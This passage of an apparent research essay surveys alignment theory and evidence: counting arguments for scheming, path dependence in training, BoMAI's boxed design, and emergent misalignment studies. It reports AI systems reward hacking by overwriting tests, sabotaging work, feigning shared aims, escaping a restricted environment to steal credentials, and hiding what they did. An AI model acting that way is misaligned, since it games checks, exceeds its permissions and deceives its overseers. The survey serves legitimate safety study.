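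Belrose and Pope blame the failure of counting arguments on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. They add that counting possible goals makes sense only if a network has something like a slot for its goal, which training fills separately from everything else. In their view, networks learn patterns of behaviour, and people describe some of these patterns as goals. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent.

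Several people who replied to the essay objected to counting functions rather than networks. Many more networks correspond to a simple function than to a complicated one, because a simple function leaves more of the network free to vary. In a toy version, every program is exactly 30 bits long. A general rule takes 10 bits, so the other 20 can be anything. A program that memorizes takes 20 bits for the training answers and 8 for its answers to new questions, which leaves only 2 bits free. There are 256 ways to fill in the 8 bits, and one of them matches the rule.

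| Kind of program | Different functions | Different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the general rule | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Memorizes, and gets new questions wrong | 255 | 1,020 |

There are 255 functions that memorize for every one that follows the rule, but programs that follow the rule outnumber those that memorize by about 1,000 to 1. So we can use a counting argument to predict that networks generalize, if we count something closer to what training searches over.

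The repaired argument doesn't settle whether to expect schemers. Let h be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and s the number of extra bits needed to make a model plan and deceive. An honest model must have the right values for the h bits, whereas a schemer can have any values for them but needs the s bits. Schemers then outnumber honest models by 2^(h−s) to 1. If h = 12 and s = 8, that is 16 to 1, but if s = 16, honest models outnumber schemers 16 to 1. Nobody has measured h or s for a real network, though one reply to the essay argues that a very capable AI would already be able to plan and deceive, which would make s small. The reply also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favours quick programs. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input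 changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

Good performance on new questions doesn't rule out scheming either, since a schemer would also answer test questions correctly. The agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin provides better evidence. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent learned to seek it. A vast number of strange rules also fit those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. A small change in the data can therefore be enough to correct a goal, at least in a simple agent that couldn't have schemed.

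The result of any count depends on how we describe the possibilities, as Thorstad found with the theorem about power. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on what we choose at random. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle.

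A commenter objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The post's author replied that this argument only counts possibilities. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author still allows that counting gives some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works. This seems right. If we know nothing about the training process, a large count of bad outcomes is a reason to investigate, but experiments on the process itself should soon outweigh it.

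### Weights, representations and behaviour

Two networks can differ in their weights, in their representations or in their behaviour. Weights are most of a network's parameters. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside the network. Behaviour is the output the network gives for each input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. If a layer has 128 units, we can rearrange them in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways without changing what the network does, as long as each unit keeps its connections. Researchers who compare representations therefore use measures that ignore such rearrangements. For safety, the more serious problem is that two networks can behave alike on every test but differ on untested inputs.

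*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys where a run's history can persist. One place is the running average of past updates that many training programs keep. If each step keeps 90 percent of the old average, an update loses half its influence in about 7 steps. At 99.9 percent, that takes about 700. The order of the data has effects that last for whole passes through the dataset. The longest-lasting traces can be in the weights, because applying the same two updates in a different order can produce different weights.

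For example, take a single weight whose error has two valleys, at −1 and +1, with a ridge between them at 0. The weight starts at 0.05 and receives two updates. One subtracts 0.1, and the other moves the weight to the bottom of the valley it is in. If the subtraction comes first, the weight crosses the ridge to −0.05 and then descends to −1. If the descent comes first, the weight goes to +1, the subtraction takes it to 0.9, and any further descent takes it back to +1. Further descent will never bring the two runs together, though a large enough random jump could.

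Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested how long such differences last in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each pair of networks started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu compared them with a similarity measure called CKA, which equals 1 when two layers treat the same images as similar to each other, and defined a history score:

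History score = 1 − (CKA at the second layer + CKA at the third layer) / 2

A history score of 0 would mean that the two networks match at both layers. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached nearly equal accuracy within 10,000 shared updates, but their average score at that point was 0.139. Mutlu trained five pairs for 50,000 shared updates. By then, accuracies within each pair differed by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, but the history score had risen from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190. With only five pairs, that rise could be chance.

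The history also affected behaviour. After 50,000 shared updates, the paired networks gave different answers on 2.93 percent of images. Their average error rates were 1.52 and 1.68 percent, which add up to 3.2 percent, only slightly more than the rate of disagreement. If all these figures refer to the same test images, the networks mostly made mistakes on different ones, which comparing their accuracy would not reveal.

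Some of the internal difference mattered little. Mutlu froze networks from the main experiment and trained a simple new classifier on each one's internal activity. With 500 examples of each digit, accuracies for the two training histories were within 0.1 points of each other. With 50 examples, the gap was about 0.6 points. Both groups of networks contained the information, but it was slightly easier to extract from one group.

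The effect also appeared when both tasks used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were rotated. These are tiny networks on an easy task, and results after 50,000 updates can't distinguish a permanent difference, like the one between two Pólya urns, from a slow return to a common endpoint.

### How long the starting point matters

Whether a trained network still reflects its starting point depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of image-recognition networks' random initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 on their scale and trained ten networks at each size. They then measured the gap in accuracy on new images between the best and worst starting sizes.

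The simplest method they used was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights a small step after each batch of images. The learning rate sets the step size. Adam, a common alternative, adjusts the step for each weight separately. A weight penalty pulls all the weights towards zero. The table gives results for batches of 128 images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training recipe | Spread in accuracy |
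|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 points |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | Almost unchanged |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a weight penalty | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| A well-tuned standard recipe for SGD | 0.0 points |

In the first row, networks from every starting size got more than 99.5 percent of their training images right, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 percent. A network can fit its training data long before its starting point stops influencing it.

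The results also show that how long is "long enough" depends on the training settings. Das and colleagues estimate that, for plain SGD, the influence of the start fades according to the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. Going from 300 to 5,000 epochs multiplies this sum by about 17. Raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by 100, and raising it a hundredfold multiplies it by 10,000. A weight penalty instead shrinks the starting weights a little at each step. Acting alone, the penalty in the table would reduce them to less than 1 percent of their original size over 300 epochs.

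The well-tuned recipe reached 94.2 percent accuracy, and Das and colleagues conclude that the settings that help networks generalize also remove the influence of the starting point. This supports the low path dependence picture for networks that people would want to use. It also suggests that adding a weight penalty to Mutlu's experiment, which had none, might make the paired networks converge, though nobody has reported trying it. But Das and colleagues' result covers only the size of the starting weights, averaged over random seeds. Even if a recipe made that size irrelevant, the seed could still determine which of several solutions a network reaches.

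For language models, the nearest evidence comes from the Pythia and PolyPythia collections, whose creators released 154 checkpoints of each run. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, examined 18 of these runs. They asked how much each piece of training text moved a model towards its own final weights:

Contribution = (distance to the final weights before the update)² − (distance after it)²

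Literary texts contributed relatively more at the start of training, and scientific and technical texts became more important later. This pattern was broadly the same across seeds. Changing only the starting weights had very little effect, and changing the order of the data had somewhat more. One run was an exception, with sudden jumps in its error and poor final performance.

The measure uses each run's own final weights, so this stability can show that two runs follow similar courses, but not that they end in the same place. In Pólya's urns, the share of red swings widely at first and then settles. A graph of how much each draw matters looks much the same for every urn, but the urns settle at different shares. Nishida and colleagues also caution that distance between weights doesn't directly measure behaviour. Their result is good evidence that ordinary changes of seed don't change the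 broad course of pretraining, but weak evidence about whether two models would make the same choice in an unusual situation.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

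The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had written invented documents about situations like those in the first group below, but none for the second group. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

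| Version | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time in the first group of scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. A prediction based only on the shared post-training would have missed this 25-point gap.

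Two other findings suggest that a bad start doesn't always lead to a bad end. The model that had read extra documents about misaligned AIs was worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added such documents late in base training instead, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training.

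Also surprisingly, most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good documents only in about the last tenth of base training, the training before post-training. In one comparison of post-trained models, the misalignment rate was 13.2 percent with good documents throughout base training and 15.2 percent with good documents only in its last 1 percent, even though the second model saw only about a tenth as many. If this process worked like Pólya's urn, such late additions would have had almost no effect. In an urn with 990 balls, half of them red, adding ten red balls raises the share of red only from 50 to 50.5 percent.

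The later part of base training could largely override the earlier part, but post-training didn't override base training. This is probably because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the scenarios were about deception and seeking power. Post-training may therefore not have acted strongly on the early difference. Training aimed at those behaviours might have removed the difference, but the experiment doesn't test that.

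The main comparison also doesn't isolate path dependence, because the models' training documents differed in content as well as timing. A cleaner test would give two models the same documents, early in one run and late in the other. The researchers also trained each version only once, which took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between seeds. They asked each question in eight formats, which shows that the gap doesn't depend on the wording, but not that a second run would reproduce it. Seed variation is probably too small to explain a 25-point gap, but it could easily explain the 2-point difference between early and late documents.

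### Predicting a particular run

Path dependence combines the practical questions of whether other runs of the same recipe predict a given run and whether an early checkpoint of that run does. Hubinger pointed out that the answers could both be yes or both be no.

| Process | Do other runs predict this one? | Does its own early state? |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's urn | No | Yes, better and better |
| Opposite-colour urn | Yes | It adds less and less |
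| Every run follows the same course | Yes | Yes |
| A coin flip at the last step decides | No | No |

A developer in the first situation should test every run, starting early, when a small correction has a large effect. In the second situation, an early check gives little assurance about the finished model, and an early correction may wear off. The results on late documents suggest that some aspects of alignment are closer to this second situation during base training. In the fourth situation, only tests of the finished model help. A single model could be in different situations for different properties. For example, its general knowledge might be the same in every run while its response to a rare temptation varies with the seed.

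Repeating a run is the most direct way to find out, but it takes many repeats to rule out an uncommon outcome. If ten runs with different seeds all turn out well, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 26 percent of such runs would turn out badly. Lowering that bound to 5 percent takes 59 runs that all turn out well. One of the 12 PolyPythia runs that Nishida and colleagues examined was an outlier. If one in 12 is the true rate, a set of ten runs would include no outlier 42 percent of the time.

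Training 59 base models would take more than a million chip-hours at the compute per model that Tice and colleagues report, and the models would still be far smaller than those leading companies release. A test that needs less compute is to train one base model and repeat only the post-training. This would show how much post-training depends on its seed and the order of its data, but every repeat would share any chance effects from training the base model.

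## Danger before convergence: exploration, irreversible harm and passing phases of training

A model can do harm during training that later improvement doesn't undo, even if the finished model will be safe. Theorists have proved that some learning agents can't approach their ideal without risking such harm. In neural networks, researchers have watched an ability appear and then vanish within a single run. But the best-documented harmful tendencies mostly grow with further training rather than fade.

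### Agents that have to try everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually earns as much as any policy could earn from the agent's current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies a strong version, in which the agent's shortfall goes to zero, and a weak version, in which only its average shortfall does. An agent that falls into a trap it can't leave meets both standards, because no policy could do better from there.

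Cohen and colleagues prove that this standard forces an agent to keep taking risks. Suppose an agent often passes a bare wire, has touched it five times and been shocked each time. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth touch. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it must eventually touch the wire again. After a sixth shock, the same argument applies to a seventh touch. The proof covers any computable way of behaving, followed for any number of steps, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. It assumes that the agent's real rewards don't stay close to the maximum forever, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to gain by exploring.

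If every attempt carries at least some fixed chance of ruin, an agent that never stops trying is certain to be ruined. Under the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as either destroyed or incapacitated. They concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But an agent with wide powers in the real world would have to lose most of them before it could no longer cause its own destruction. The theorem covers every event, so it also applies to a disaster that harms other people.

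The theorem gives no timescale, so a finite example helps. Suppose an agent has 1,000 untried actions, each with an independent 0.001 chance of being ruinous. If it tries them all, its chance of survival is about 37 percent, as with the daily accident risk in the first section. If it tries only 100, its chance of survival is about 90 percent, but it has only a 1-in-10 chance of finding the best action, assuming all 1,000 are equally likely to be the best. A real agent can settle for that, and should if ruin is bad enough, but an asymptotically optimal agent can't do so permanently.

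Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is more dangerous than most simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed as if every mistake were recoverable takes no account of catastrophic ones.

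AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent, which values reward 10 percent less for each step it has to wait. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially sees a 50 percent chance that this step will never come. At the start, a plan that tries the second button once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for a plan that never tries it. If the agent tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 percent sure that the button will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying the button and won't discover the reward if it starts at step 1,000.

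Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, and it bothered him that he would never know.

### Losing ambition in the limit

An agent can also leave the exploring to someone who knows the dangers. The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to learn more from it. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and stops handing over control. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may do no better than a mediocre mentor, but it doesn't require the agent to test every danger. Mentee's users have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they are worried about.

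*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, an agent that has a mentor and is also designed not to seek power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. It tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give no reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward, so it gains nothing from power outside the room.

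But BoMAI acts on beliefs about its situation that it has to learn. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well. If BoMAI held the second belief, it might try to trick the operator into doing something in the outside world that later changed the stored number.

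The design discourages this second belief by giving less weight to world-models that need more memory during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens only has to track the room, so it should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless world-models approaches 1.

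| What the proof assumes | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The true world and the mentor's true policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses | Otherwise BoMAI may never form accurate beliefs. Meeting this condition makes the design far too expensive to run. |
| Any accurate enough model that isn't harmless needs more memory than the true one | Otherwise the penalty could favour the dangerous belief. |
| The room blocks information, and nobody tampers with the computer | Otherwise BoMAI could gain by influencing the outside world during an episode. |

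The second assumption is the least secure. Cohen and colleagues support it only with a rough check, which found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments. If a dangerous model needed less memory than the true one, a harsher penalty would make the problem worse.

The order of the limits matters too. The theorem takes the number of episodes to infinity first and makes the penalty harsher afterwards. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10 more units of memory than the true one, and a crude, inaccurate model needs 1,000 fewer. With β = 1/2, the dangerous model starts with about a thousandth of the true model's weight. With the harsher penalty of β = 1/10, it starts with a ten-billionth. But the harsher penalty also lowers the true model's starting weight relative to the crude one. If each episode's evidence favours the true model over the crude one by a factor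 of 10, the true model overtakes the crude one after about 300 episodes with β = 1/2 and after 1,000 with β = 1/10. A harsher penalty can therefore delay safety even as it makes eventual safety more likely.

In the meantime, people depend on the room, the door and the mentor, who makes all of BoMAI's exploratory choices. These safeguards work even while BoMAI's beliefs are wrong, but the operator still leaves the room having read whatever BoMAI wrote. Because the mentor can demonstrate that opening the door ends BoMAI's reward, Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. They call this argument "hand-waving" and don't offer a proof. Like Hubinger's account of how deception could arise, the argument depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If BoMAI learned about the outside world first, it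 could make such plans before it understood that they were pointless.

### Safe at both ends

A training run can be dangerous even if the final model is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model's capability rises evenly from 0 to 1 over ten steps of training, while its misalignment falls evenly from 1 to 0. At each step, the chance of a disaster is 10 percent times capability times misalignment. This chance is zero at the start, when the model has no capability, and at the end, when it has no misalignment. It peaks at 2.5 percent at step 5, when both values are 0.5. Over the whole run, the chance of at least one disaster is about 15 percent.

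| Course of training | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Both change evenly over ten steps | 15% |
| Both change evenly over five steps | 8% |
| Misalignment reaches 0 by step 5, capability rises over all ten | 4% |
| Capability reaches 1 by step 5, misalignment falls over all ten | 26% |
| Both change evenly over ten steps, but the model can affect the outside world only from step 8 | 2.5% |

All five runs begin and end with zero risk, so we can't use a result about the endpoint to distinguish between them. The last row matters most for real training, because a checkpoint that nobody runs can't harm anyone. Developers can therefore reduce the risk from a bad phase by limiting what the model can reach until the phase is over, provided they know when it ends. The calculation assumes that misalignment falls as training continues, which isn't true of every training run.

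### An ability that fades

There is good evidence that a network can gain an ability during training and then lose it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. They trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input showed some labelled characters and then one to identify, and the labelled ones always included a character of the same kind. The network could either copy the label from the matching example or memorize the label for each kind of character.

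To find out which method a network was using, Singh and colleagues replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random, so that only a network that learned from the examples could do better than chance. The networks became good at this test and later lost the ability, even though their error on the training task kept falling. Most of the experiments ran for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had found no sign of a decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked.

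The error on the training task couldn't reveal the change, because it measured how well the network did the task, not how. Making the networks deeper didn't reliably preserve the ability. Adding more kinds of character slowed its decline, and a penalty on large weights may have prevented it. In Das and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty also removed most of the influence of a network's starting weights. Whether an ability lasts can therefore depend on a setting that developers often choose for other reasons.

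In a follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) explain why the ability appears at all if longer training favours something else. They reproduced the effect in a transformer with only two layers. The network eventually used a hybrid method. It remembered which label belonged to each character, but used that memory only to choose between the labels in the input. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the input, the network followed the swapped examples early in training, but later gave the labels it had memorized.

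Both methods used almost the same second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first layer. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start. They also found that in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow growth of the hybrid method that later replaced it. When they made the character to be identified an exact copy of one of the examples, in-context learning lasted.

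These results show that a transient phase can be an orderly part of training, with a cause that researchers can find and remove. They also show that a network can stop using the method it used at an earlier checkpoint even while its error is falling. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the results don't show that large language models will lose the ability.

### Misalignment that arrives late

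In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, nearly all with two random seeds. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

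Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed, which makes seven affected runs. Schreiber and Goldstein looked in each affected run for the last checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly.

| Run | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment (of 40 steps) | Share of the coding task learned by then |
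|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task before they became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training before this happened and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. OpenAI doesn't give customers checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers cut its learning rate to 3 percent of the default instead. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

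Early stopping worked much less well when the training material was closer to the harm. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task. None could keep 90 percent of the skill without the misalignment. This makes sense because a model that learns to give dangerous medical advice is already learning to disregard people's safety.

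Some of the checkpoints that showed no significant difference may still have been slightly misaligned. With the first seed, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than its secure-code copy on a ten-point scale, but the researchers counted it as unaffected because the result narrowly missed their threshold. Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse and counted as misaligned. Stopping early may also leave a tendency in place that ordinary questions don't reveal. When the researchers used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version.

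*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about how such tendencies come and go. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse this, and the model then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

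Rao and colleagues also tracked changes in the model's weights, looking for the sudden turn that an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw a spike around step 200 in the first round, but it didn't coincide with the misbehaviour or recur in later rounds.

Their study covers one model and mostly one kind of advice, and it reproduced the original misalignment, so it casts more doubt on claims about how quickly misalignment comes and goes than on whether it exists. It also suggests checking whether an incidental difference between the two sets of code affected when misalignment appeared in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. Their comparison with secure code controls for the general effects of fine-tuning, but not for such a difference.

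### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned from bad examples that researchers had chosen. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover bad behaviour by itself. It can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by overwriting the tests that check its code.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarize a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. That team trained a model on documents describing reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. It sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. The team could reduce the wider misalignment by preventing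 the cheating, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat often and sometimes cheated in unfamiliar settings too. But the researchers found almost no other misalignment, even though both models can become misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples. The researchers suspect the documents may have led the earlier model to associate cheating with a malicious character. They acknowledge that their own training may have been too short or too narrow.

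Anthropic researchers have since run a larger experiment in which they did not try to prevent the cheating. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack. When there was no obvious grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current task.

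This partly agrees with Yudelson and Ivanov, whose models also misbehaved mainly where they could gain a score, but the larger model went much further to get one. The result also shows how much BoMAI's design depends on the sealed room. Like BoMAI, the larger model seemed to optimize only for reward in the current episode, but the simulated exercises gave it access to outside systems during the episode, so attacking them could raise its score.

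### Which checkpoints to test

A harmful tendency can disappear during training, persist to the end, or appear only with further training. The three cases need different responses, and testing a single checkpoint can't distinguish them. The table shows how often a made-up model misbehaves at two points in its training.

| What happens to the tendency | Halfway | At the end | What the developer should do |
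|---|---|---|---|
| It passes | 8% | 0% | Restrict what the model can reach and continue training |
| It persists | 8% | 8% | Change the training |
| It comes with further training | 0% | 8% | Stop earlier or change the later training |

A developer who tests only the halfway checkpoint can't distinguish the first two cases, and one who tests only the finished model can't distinguish the last two. Early stopping is the right response to late misalignment, but in the first case it would preserve the model at its worst. Testing at both points can still miss a short phase. If a phase lasts 5 steps and the developer tests every 20 steps, the chance of catching it is 25 percent.

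A temporary improvement can mislead too. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded instruction never to cheat. Cheating fell at first but soon rose again. Anyone who had tested the model during the dip might have concluded that the instruction worked.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, comes closest to a real case of harm that passes. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, earlier versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. All of the severe incidents involved these earlier versions, which Anthropic staff and some outside users had already tried, and happened before some of the company's most effective training changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss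 of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic calls the final model "greatly improved" but doesn't think the behaviour has disappeared completely.

The developers' changes to the training therefore reduced the tendency but didn't eliminate it. The earlier versions were also less likely to take unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model. But a more capable model may do more damage when it misbehaves, so, as in the ten-step calculation, a lower rate of misbehavior doesn't guarantee a lower risk.

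Anthropic had anticipated that a model could damage internal systems before release. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's alignment before making the model widely available to its staff. A review at this stage can prevent such harm, but only if its tests can detect the problem. After later incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. It has also added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules.

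## When a result about unlimited agents binds real ones

Early agents can do harm before they come close to the ideal, but some results about the ideal already apply to them. If a problem remains even for an agent with unlimited computing power, faster computers won't solve it. This is the best defence of limit-case reasoning. Looking for such problems is a good way to find gaps in people's understanding, but finding one is weaker evidence that the problem is hard, because there may be a solution no one has thought of yet. A proof of impossibility rules that out, but its assumptions may not hold in the cases that matter.

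### From Poe's automaton to Deep Blue

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that a person must be hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Unbounded analysis*, Poe reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move has to follow from the previous one.

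Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, supplied the idea that Poe lacked. A program can consider every legal move, every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. It can then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, to find out whether a position is won, drawn or lost. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But with about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves by each side, there are around 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶.)

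Nobody could run this program, but it showed what a chess program has to do. Shannon kept the backward reasoning and replaced the end of the game with a rough score for the position a few moves ahead, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. In 1997, 47 years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That took further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative. Without pruning, looking eight turns ahead, four by each side, means scoring about 656 billion positions. In the best case, pruning gets the same answer by scoring about 1.6 million.

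Shannon knew the perfect solution but not which approximation would work. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Brute Force*, he expected a program that searched every move to a fixed depth to be slow and weak, and preferred one that looked only at promising moves. In the early 1970s, programs that searched every move with alpha-beta pruning overtook the selective ones. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes how Ken Thompson and Joe Condon took brute force further in 1977 with Belle, a computer they built for chess.

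The perfect player is also a poor guide to real games. Shannon pointed out that two such players would study the board for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw, before either had moved a piece. Chess programs have improved enormously since 1950, but they still can't work out the result from the starting position.

Poe made a mistake of this kind in his Southern Literary Messenger essay. The chess-playing Turk sometimes lost, and Poe took this as evidence that it wasn't a machine, because he thought the principle that let a machine win one game could be extended to win them all. He was nearly right about the principle, since exhaustive search does win from every winnable position. But he expected a real machine to match the ideal one, and ignored how much more computation the ideal one needs.

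### What stays hard without limits on computation

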